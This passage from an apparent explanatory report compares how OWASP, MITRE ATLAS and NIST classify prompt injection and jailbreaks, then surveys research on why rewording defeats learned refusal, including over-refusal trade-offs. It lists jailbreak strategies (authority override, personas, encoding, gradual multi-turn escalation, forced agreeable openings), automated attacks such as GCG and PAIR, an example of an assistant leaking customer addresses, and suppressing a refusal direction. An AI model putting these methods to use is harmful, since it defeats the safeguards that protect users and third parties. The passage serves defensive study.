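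In 2026 OWASP widened the entry and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure. It now covers anything an application places in the model's context that users aren't meant to see, including descriptions of the model's tools and passages from internal policies. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP treats exposure as making other attacks worse. For instance, a description of an assistant's tools shows an attacker what the assistant could do for them. Invicti, which sells security software, also reports that the entry's severity scale runs from informational to critical.

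### The incident record for prompt injection

Prompt injection has come first in every edition of OWASP's list. Until 2026, the ranking depended on its contributing practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project also assembled a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the incidents, and that 6,639 of the records (about 86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

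Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only the number of incidents. It kept first place because the vote carries much more weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that each risk received one score out of 100 from the voters and another based on the incident record. A risk that scored 100 with the voters and 10 on the record would score 77.5 overall, ahead of a risk that scored 70 with the voters and 90 on the record, which would score 75.

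OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the danger. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

The count cannot establish that, because there could be few recorded incidents due to successful defences, a lack of attackers, or attacks that gain too little for anyone to report. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people had attempted and how many the defences had stopped, which a database of successful attacks does not show.

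The low count may also be partly due to how people describe incidents. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email gets an assistant to send out a confidential contract. The public report may cover the leaked contract in detail but include little about the email, perhaps because the company never found it. A classifier could then reasonably record the incident as disclosure. Prompt injection usually causes some further harm, so counts based on the harm will tend to miss it.

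The figure is even harder to interpret because OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. A low total for LLM01 does not show whether jailbreaks are rare, injections are rare, or both. Jailbreaks may also be less likely to enter a vulnerability database, because when a user talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, there may be no single flaw for the vendor to fix and announce.

Misinformation had the opposite result. It did poorly in the vote but ranked high in the incident record, and Respan reports that this was the largest gap of any entry. OWASP moved it from ninth to seventh and warned that practitioners were underestimating it. OWASP applied the same weights to both entries, but it concluded that the voters had underrated misinformation and that the incident record had undercounted prompt injection. Both conclusions may be right, but the one about prompt injection needs more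 support, because accepting it means trusting the experts' opinion over the only incident data OWASP had.

The vote and the record matched most closely on Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. This entry covers damage done by a model with more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Many successful injections would do little harm without excessive agency, so the record may include under this entry some of the harm that practitioners had in mind when they voted for injection.

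### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. OWASP ranks the risks to an application, whereas ATLAS breaks an attack into the attacker's methods, which it calls techniques, and purposes, which it calls tactics. Privilege Escalation, for example, is the tactic of gaining more access than one should have, and an attacker may use several techniques to achieve it. An incident usually involves several techniques, so someone using ATLAS can record each of them.

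In the version of July 2026, MITRE gives prompt injection and jailbreaking separate entries, neither of which is a subtype of the other. AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, covers malicious prompts that cause a model to act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions and follow the attacker's. The attacker may want a first foothold in a system, from which to take further steps. MITRE divides the technique into three sub-techniques:

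- **Direct (AML.T0051.000):** the attacker is a user of the model and types the prompt. The aim may be to gain a foothold in the system or to misuse the model itself, for instance to produce harmful content.
- **Indirect (AML.T0051.001):** the prompt reaches the model through a separate source of data, such as a website or a database. The target may be a user who has no idea that it is there.
- **Triggered (AML.T0051.002):** the prompt takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment. For example, an instruction might wait in a mailbox until the owner asks an assistant to sort the mail.

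MITRE added Triggered in November 2025, mainly with agents in mind. Triggered describes when a prompt takes effect, while Direct and Indirect describe the route it takes, so the instruction in the mailbox is both Indirect and Triggered.

MITRE's entry for LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054, covers getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails so that it produces output it is supposed to withhold. Guardrails can include filters outside the model, so the entry is wider than a definition based on safety training alone. Getting a forbidden answer past a service's output filter counts as a jailbreak under MITRE's definition, even if the model never learned to refuse the request.

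MITRE connects jailbreaking to three tactics. Defense Evasion means getting past the model's safeguards to obtain information or harmful content. Privilege Escalation means getting the model to use its tools on the attacker's behalf. Command and Control means using a jailbroken agent as a channel for directing an attack already under way. The last two have little to do with the usual picture of jailbreaking as a way to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, and are closer to the harms people associate with prompt injection.

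The entry also lists nine common strategies for writing a jailbreak prompt. They fall roughly into five groups, according to what the attacker changes:

- **Authority:** the attacker claims that new instructions replace the old ones, or presents compliance as necessary for some more important task.
- **Setting:** the attacker gives the model a persona, or places the request inside a story or a hypothetical case.
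- **Form:** the attacker encodes or translates the request, demands the answer in a strict format, or asks for an analysis or template that would contain the forbidden material.
- **Pace:** the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns.
- **The start of the answer:** the attacker adds a word of agreement to the prompt, which can make a refusal less likely.

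MITRE also describes programs that generate these prompts. Some automate the strategies above, and others search for strings of tokens that look like nonsense to a person. Some of these programs need access to the model's weights, while others only need to send it questions and read the replies.

MITRE has separate entries for jailbreaking and prompt injection, but they overlap. The first jailbreaking strategy it lists is instruction override, which it also describes as the usual purpose of a prompt injection. Direct injection includes misusing a model to produce harmful content, which is also a goal of jailbreaking. So if a user overrides a chatbot's instructions and gets a forbidden answer, both entries fit. ATLAS allows an analyst to record both, but two analysts could each choose a different one and still follow the definitions.

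A third entry, AML.T0061 (LLM Prompt Self-Replication), suggests how MITRE sees the two working together. It covers an injection that makes a model copy the attacker's prompt into its output, from which the prompt can spread to other models. MITRE notes that attackers typically pair such a prompt with other malicious instructions, such as a jailbreak. In that case, the injection gets the text into the model's context, and the jailbreak is part of what the text does there. Brodt and colleagues describe the same sequence, treating injection and jailbreaking as steps in one attack.

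MITRE differs most clearly from OWASP on changes to a model's weights. It counts retraining an open model, or altering or removing parts of it, so that it refuses less as a jailbreak. No prompt is necessary at that stage, so this cannot be a form of prompt injection. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 edition puts fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour under LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning. The ATLAS jailbreak technique therefore corresponds to at least two OWASP entries, and LLM01 corresponds to at least two ATLAS techniques.

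Figures from the two catalogues may not be directly comparable. A count of ATLAS jailbreaks may include modified models downloaded from a public website, and these can be produced without attacking a running application.

MITRE also grades how far each technique has progressed from research into real attacks. LLM Jailbreak and Direct injection have the highest grade, "realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents. Indirect and Triggered injection have the grade below, "demonstrated". The grade shows whether attacks have happened, not how often, so it is consistent with the low count in OWASP's record. The grades suggest that indirect injection, which worries developers of agents most, had less public evidence of real attacks when MITRE last revised these entries in May 2026.

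### NIST's arrangement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses another classification in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It defines a "direct prompting attack" as any attack that a user carries out by prompting the model. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's text is combined with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's developer. Indirect prompt injection is listed separately because the attacker works through material that the model reads.

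Under this arrangement, a jailbreak can also be a direct injection but does not have to be. Jailbreaking a model that has no system prompt is a direct prompting attack but not an injection, which agrees with Willison. NIST's umbrella term also keeps one advantage of OWASP's broad category, since a developer can use it for an attack by a user before finding out which rule failed, without stretching the meaning of "prompt injection". The term is less useful when outside text causes a trained refusal to fail, because NIST's definition of a jailbreak assumes that the attacker is the user.

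An appendix in OWASP's 2026 edition matches its ten risks to nine outside frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not this NIST taxonomy.

### One incident under each scheme

Suppose the bookshop's assistant can look up orders, and the shop has given it access to every customer's records. The model learned in safety training to refuse requests for private people's home addresses. A customer presents such a request as part of a harmless task, and the assistant looks up and gives out three other customers' addresses. The shop's system prompt has no rule about addresses, and the assistant does not reveal the prompt.

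| Scheme | How the customer got past the model | Why the records were within reach | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2023 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| OWASP 2025 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| OWASP 2026 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
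| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage |

The 2023 edition fits this incident least well. Its general definition of prompt injection covers the attack, because the customer manipulated the model through crafted input. But its definition of jailbreaking requires the user to overwrite or reveal the system prompt, and the customer did neither, so the attack is not a jailbreak under that edition's wording.

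Under the 2025 edition, the attack is both prompt injection and jailbreaking, since the model disregarded a safety rule. The shop would file the attack under LLM01 and the exposed addresses under LLM02. LLM07 does not apply, because the system prompt stayed hidden. By Respan's account, the attack is also both under the 2026 edition, because the attacker was the user. The shop might also need OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, which covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. An assistant that only looks up orders is near the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both in such cases.

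Under ATLAS, the jailbreak was a means of Privilege Escalation because the customer used it to reach records through the assistant's tool. An analyst could add AML.T0051.000, Direct injection, because the customer typed a malicious prompt that made the model act in an unintended way. But the customer did not override any instruction from the shop, so the case for adding it is weaker than if the shop's instructions had banned the disclosure. In NIST's terms, this is a direct prompting attack, specifically a jailbreak, and it compromises privacy.

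If the same request had arrived in a product review and the assistant had included the addresses in a public reply, the result and the excessive access would be the same, but the first column would change. OWASP's 2025 edition would still classify the attack as a jailbreak, while the 2026 edition, as Respan describes it, would classify it only as an indirect injection. An ATLAS analyst would record both AML.T0051.001, for the way the request arrived, and AML.T0054, for the refusal that failed.

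## Why rewording a request can get past learned refusal

A safety-trained model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked the company's reasoning model o3 for the same electrical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two ways. It answered fully when the question read like a technical exercise, and refused when the wording hinted more strongly at a harmful purpose. They explain that OpenAI had traditionally trained ChatGPT's models to learn a "refusal boundary", with full compliance on one side and outright refusal on the other.

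### The refusal region

Let p(x) be the probability that a model refuses a request x. The refusal region is the set of requests that the model is more likely than not to refuse:

R = { x : p(x) > 1/2 }

The refusal boundary is where p(x) equals 1/2. Someone who jailbreaks a model by rewording starts with a request P inside R. They apply a transformation T, which changes the wording, setting, format or stated purpose but keeps what P asks for, and they send T(P) instead. If M(T(P)) is the model's answer, the jailbreak works when two conditions hold:

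1. T(P) lies outside R, so the model will probably not refuse it.
2. Judge(M(T(P)), P) is true, which means that the answer provides what P asked for.

The second condition comes from *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The judge, which may be a person or another model, compares the answer with P, not T(P), because T(P) can look so different from P that its purpose is hard to recognise.

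Moving a request outside the region where the model refuses is therefore not enough to get a useful answer. Wei and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, successful jailbreaks and "unclear" outcomes, such as a recipe for a bath bomb in reply to a question about a bomb. When they sent GPT-3.5 Turbo requests in an encoded form, 91% of the outcomes were unclear, largely because the model could not read the encoding.

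The refusal region is a set of requests. When rewording works, it moves the request out of the region, and the answer changes. The region stays where it is because rewording doesn't change the model's weights. The region can also be defined over the model's internal states. Rewording then moves the representation that the request produces, and researchers can test for a boundary by measuring representations. Under either definition, the region belongs to a model in a particular setting, because a new system prompt can change p(x) for the same x.

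*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", because rewording the prompt changes the model's output even though the intent stays the same. As a remedy, the paper tests training a model to refuse the reworded request just as it refuses the plain one.

Responding the same way to every rewording of a request is a reasonable goal when the text still reveals the user's aim, but the text often doesn't reveal it. A fireworks technician and an arsonist could type the same question, and a model with no other information about them has to treat both alike. Some failures at the boundary between refusing and complying come from poor training, but others occur because the model's decision can depend only on its input.

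### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and researchers still use both. The first, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. A model first trains on a huge range of text, including many languages, codes and formats. Its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of prompts. If a harmful request arrives in a form that only the first stage covered, the model may understand it but not have learned to refuse it.

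The second reason is competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. If the other objectives outweigh safety, the model answers.

The explanations fit different families of reframing:

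| Family | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Encoding, translation, or replacing sensitive words | Mismatched generalization |
| Unusual output formats, or many unrelated requests at once | Mismatched generalization |
| A persona with detailed rules of behaviour | Competing objectives |
| Limits on the style or vocabulary of the reply | Competing objectives |
| Asking for an agreeable start to the answer | Competing objectives |
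| A fictional or hypothetical setting | Could be either |

The last row is uncertain because a story can be unlike the prompts used in safety training and can also include an instruction to stay in character. Wei and colleagues left open the question of conversations that gradually approach a forbidden request.

The test of competing objectives used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly, 22% when the prompt also told it to begin with an eager opening, and 6% when the prompt told it to begin with a neutral greeting instead. This suggests that the eager opening mattered, not just the presence of an extra instruction. With only 32 requests, though, the last two rates represent seven successes and two, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

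Encoded requests provide some of the evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read them, but GPT-4 could, and it gave forbidden answers to 34%. GPT-4's safety training had not kept up with this new skill. Wei and colleagues concluded that increasing model size alone would not solve the problem, because each new ability adds inputs that safety training has to cover.

They also argued that RLHF inherently trades off safety against the model's earlier behavior, because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. But a large enough reward for refusing can outweigh this penalty on the training prompts, so the penalty better explains why refusals are never absolute than why a particular rewording succeeds.

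These tests used models from 2023. Wei and colleagues described their confirmation as indirect because outsiders could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. The explanations also overlap in practice, since the most effective prompts combined several techniques. The best one got GPT-4 to give forbidden answers to 94% of the requests.

More recent work supports the idea that refusals depend heavily on wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that popular safety test sets are full of openly alarming phrases that a real attacker would probably avoid. When they rewrote the requests without these phrases, keeping the aim and the details, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on the AdvBench test set and from 10.55% to 79.10% on the HarmBench test set.

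These figures would barely have changed if refusals depended only on a request's aim. But some rewrites also moved the request into an imaginary setting, so vocabulary alone may not explain the whole rise. The researchers used a language model to judge the answers, and they work at Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers. The test can't show whether the models failed to notice the aim or noticed it and answered anyway.

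### Why the first few words matter

A third explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called it "shallow safety alignment".

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared chat models with the same models before safety training. It measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would.

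Two further results fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and "but I cannot". In ordinary text, help rarely follows such an opening, so the base model had already learned to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making the opening likely.

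Qi and colleagues suggest why the usual training methods mainly affect the opening of a response. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer. The reward model therefore has almost no such text to penalise.

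Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why almost all the learning in refusal training happens at the start of the refusal. When a model trains on an example answer, the push towards each correct token is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose that before refusal training, the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95. The push is then about 20 times stronger at the first word (0.98) than at the later one (0.05).

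The paper's proof assumes that the later probabilities approach 1. In its measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, because there are many ways to phrase a sentence. At 0.5 the push is about half as strong as at the start, a smaller drop than the proof describes, so the mechanism probably explains only part of why the training is shallow.

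The shallow refusal argument helps explain why a jailbreak often produces a complete answer instead of a hesitant one. A rewording only has to change the probabilities of the first few words, because the model tends to continue consistently with them. The argument also explains more specifically why an agreeable opening competes with refusal. It is less useful for predicting which rewordings will work, since it doesn't explain why one version of a request leads to "I cannot" and another does not.

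Qi and colleagues deepened the refusal training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it further on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Before this, when the model's reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it carried on with that answer in 42.1% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 2.8%. The success rate of automatically generated nonsense strings on the same instructions fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model can turn towards a harmful continuation at any point in its answer. They recommend training it to recover throughout.

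### A toy model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives each request a refusal score based on two features, each of which is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

score = 2 × harmful aim + 3 × alarming wording − 3.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of refusal. A score of zero gives a probability of 1/2, so the refusal region contains every request with a positive score. Alarming wording has more weight than the request's aim, which is consistent with the finding that refusals depend heavily on wording.

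A harmless request in alarming words might be a programmer's question about how to kill a process on their computer. The developer of this imaginary model could respond to jailbreaks by making it more cautious, which means raising the constant from −3.5 to −1.5:

| Request | Harmful aim | Alarming wording | Refusal probability, constant −3.5 | Refusal probability, constant −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
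| Plain harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Same aim, reworded | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Harmless, in alarming words | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary request | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With the original constant, rewording lowers the harmful request's score from 1.5 to −1.5, which takes it out of the refusal region. The new constant brings the reworded request back into that region, but it also brings in the programmer's question, which the model now refuses more often than the reworded request. The model now refuses even ordinary requests almost one time in five.

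No constant avoids this. Before the constant is added, the reworded harmful request scores 2 and the harmless but alarming one scores 3. Any constant that raises the harmful request's score above zero also raises the harmless one's above 1, so the model refuses the harmless request with a probability of more than 0.73. As long as wording affects the score more than aim does, the developer can reduce jailbreaks of this kind only by accepting more over-refusal.

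The solution is to change the weights. If the aim had a weight of 3 and the wording a weight of 2, with a constant of −2.5, the model would refuse the reworded harmful request with probability 0.62 and the programmer's question with probability 0.38. The developer would still have errors to balance, but the model would now be more likely to refuse the harmful request than the programmer's question.

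Researchers can measure a similar difference in real models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything risky. They used two quantities from signal detection theory, a statistical framework for studying decisions under uncertainty:

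d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily overall. Raising the toy model's constant lowers c, while shifting weight from a request's wording to its aim raises d′.

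The system prompts mostly affected c, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 under prompts that emphasised refusing. Every model's c was lower under the refusal prompts. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, this drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More precise instructions also made models refuse more readily, without reliably improving d′.

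d′ varied much more between models than between prompts. This suggests that developers have to improve the model itself if they want it to tell the two kinds of request apart, since a sterner system prompt mainly makes it more cautious. The result is firmer for the ten open models than for the three leading commercial ones, which answered only 28 to 30 requests under each condition. Another weakness is that a small language model classified the replies. A person who checked 105 replies from the commercial models agreed with the final labels 68.6% of the time.

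Defences can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared defences for diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. Two existing defences led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, but they raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

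In an earlier example, Wei and colleagues tried role-play prompts on Claude v1.3. None worked, probably because Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role play, but the model also refused a harmless request in the same format. The training seems to have made it refuse requests in that format, which stopped role-play attacks and some legitimate use. Other techniques still got past its refusals.

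Researchers disagree about why models give too much weight to wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to treat prompts that only seem toxic as similar to prompts that are. Training it to refuse toxic prompts then also teaches it to refuse the ones that only seem toxic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes the problem more to the safety examples, whose formulaic refusals make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the trade-off is partly a product of training and could become less severe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports less over-refusal, with safety preserved, after training that made the model treat the two kinds of prompt as less similar.

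### A model may recognise harm and still comply

The toy model combines everything into one score, so every failure looks like a failure to detect harm. A real model might detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research suggesting that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that detecting a harmful request is distinct from refusing it.

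This matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. Suppose that a model refuses only if it recognises the harm and then acts on it:

probability of refusal = probability of recognising harm × probability of refusing once it has

If one model recognizes 20% of harmful requests and refuses 90% of those it recognizes, while another recognizes 90% and refuses 20% of those, both refuse 18% of harmful requests. Perfect recognition would raise the first model's refusal rate to 90% but the second's only to 20%, so the second needs to learn to refuse the requests it already recognizes as harmful.

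This objection doesn't affect the definition of the refusal region, which depends only on whether the model refuses, not why. A request that the model recognises as harmful but answers is still outside the region. The objection does rule out the simpler explanation that every successful rewording disguises the harm. That explanation fits mismatched generalization reasonably well but fits competing objectives poorly, because there the model may recognise the harm and give more weight to something else.

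### Conversations, sampling and reasoning

A boundary around single requests also fits poorly with long conversations. Xu and colleagues describe a family of attacks that build context over several turns until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. Each message may be harmless by itself. The usual reply is to let x stand for the whole conversation so far. Each new message then produces a new x, and the conversation can reach the forbidden answer by leaving the region or never entering it. This definition works, but it makes the region much harder to map, because the same final question may be inside it after one conversation and outside it after another.

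A request inside the region can also get an answer by chance, because models usually pick each token partly at random. In the toy model, the plain harmful request is refused with probability 0.82. If someone sends it ten times without rewording it, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%.

Real models show the same weakness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that four fairly small open models refused inconsistently when given 876 plainly worded harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 54.9% of plain instructions by varying the sampling settings. They attribute this to shallow training, since an unlucky first word can be enough to make the model miss the refusal. Their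 deeper training cut the figure to 11.3%.

The definition allows for chance because p(x) is a probability. The threshold of 1/2 is only a convention for saying whether a model is more likely to refuse than to answer. A developer who wants less than a 1% chance of any answer in ten independent attempts needs a refusal probability of about 0.999 on each attempt, so the region that matters for security is much smaller than R.

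The logistic curve also explains why behaviour near the boundary is so unstable. Adding 0.5 to a score of zero raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 62%, while adding 0.5 to a score of 3.5 raises it only from 97% to 98%. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and paraphrased each ambiguous version four times. The paraphrases kept the meaning and were not attempts to defeat the model, yet small changes in wording often changed whether an answer was safe.

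In models that reason before answering, the decision to refuse may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to a decision. The training's effect was spread over the assessment and strongest around the decision, rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match.

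In such a model, p(x) is an average over all the reasoning that the request might lead to. The boundary still exists, but a rewording has to affect the conclusion of the model's assessment as well as the first words of its reply. That may be harder, though o3 showed that it is not always hard. Its reasoning cited the weapons policy on the refused version of the pyrotechnics question but treated the other version as a technical calculation.

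OpenAI responded by relying less on the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues centred safety training on whether the model's answer was safe. The model still had to refuse users who clearly stated a harmful aim, even when they asked only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. During reinforcement learning, each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the two scores were multiplied to give the reward. A dangerous answer therefore got no reward however helpful it was, while a limited answer or an explained refusal could still get a good one. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did, and safety on malicious requests was about the same. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own models, using around 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

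With this approach, a reworded request that leaves the refusal region is less likely to succeed as a jailbreak. The model may give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a judge comparing that answer with P would find that the attacker did not get what they wanted. But the model now has to judge its own answers well, which is also difficult. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers were much safer when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task.

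## Whether models contain a refusal boundary that jailbreaks cross

A model's behaviour shows a boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers, but it is less obvious that its representations contain a matching boundary. For one to exist, refused requests would have to produce similar representations, and a jailbreak would have to work by moving a request's representation away from them. Since 2024, researchers have found good evidence that many jailbreaks weaken internal signals connected with refusal. They disagree about the shape of the boundary and about whether a jailbroken model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it and answers anyway.

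### How researchers look for a boundary

Most of the studies follow some or all of these steps:

1. The researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the representation of each request at a chosen layer. They usually take it from the last token, because a token's representation can draw on everything before it but nothing after it.
2. They average the representations in each set and find the direction that leads from one average to the other. Some train a probe to separate the two sets instead.
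3. They give the model jailbreak prompts and measure where the representations fall along this direction.
4. They change the representation along the direction while the model is running, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The first three steps can establish only that jailbreaks and movement go together. The fourth tests whether movement causes the change in behaviour.

Suppose a representation consisted of only two numbers, with harmless requests averaging (2, 0) and harmful ones (6, 3). The averages are 5 units apart. A jailbreak prompt at (3, 2) is 2 units from the harmless average, measured along the line to the harmful one. If the boundary were halfway, at 2.5 units, the prompt would be just on the harmless side, and the model would probably answer it.

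The prompt is also 1 unit off to the side of that line, which a measurement along the line doesn't capture. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, so a prompt can be off to the side in many directions, and some of them matter.

### Where jailbreak prompts fall

In an early study of this kind, *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) examined four open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, similar in length and format so that harmfulness would be the main difference. They reduced each model's representation of each prompt to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

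Three automated attacks produced the jailbreak prompts from 100 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. GCG adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens, AutoDAN evolves a prompt that still reads fluently, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the average distance from the harmless centre, measured along the line between the two centres.

| Model | Original requests | GCG, failed / successful | AutoDAN, failed / successful | PAIR, failed / successful |
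|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the successful prompts were closer to the harmless centre than the failed ones were. On Llama-2 7B, where the centres are 90.5 units apart, successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts were almost exactly halfway between them. This may be partly because both attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, although Lin and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they let the attacks continue.

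However, the averages do not fit a single boundary at a fixed point on this line. On Llama-2 7B, the PAIR prompts that failed were closer to the harmless centre (37.5) than the GCG prompts that succeeded (45.5). One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures, so a rewritten request could leave the refusal region and still fail.

PAIR on Gemma 7B is the exception among the twelve comparisons. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounted for 8% of the variation in Gemma's representations, compared with at least 43% in Llama-2 7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that Gemma separated the two poorly because its developers had not explicitly trained it for safety.

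In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on three Llama models and two versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words, such as a question about stealing personal information and one about protecting it. From about the tenth layer of Llama-2 7B onwards, their probes identified the harmful request with close to 99% accuracy.

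In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the jailbreak prompts as safe, but this is weak evidence because the probes were less accurate there. In the last ten layers of Llama-2 7B, they still classified prompts that set the request inside a layered story, a coding exercise or another task as safe. They classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful, even though the researchers had selected jailbreaks that worked.

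The two studies reached different results for PAIR on the same model. Lin and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless requests than any other group of attacks was, while He and colleagues' probes classified them as harmful. The studies used different reference prompts and different methods of finding the direction, and a prompt can be near the harmless requests along one direction but far from them along another. Whether a jailbreak "crosses the boundary" therefore depends on how the researchers defined the boundary.

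### Tests of cause

In the best-known causal test, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that strongly affected refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

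This result complicates the explanation for Gemma's poor separation in Lin and colleagues' study. Arditi and colleagues list the same model as preference-trained, and they found a working refusal direction in it. Gemma may have had a refusal signal that Lin and colleagues' two-number summary did not capture.

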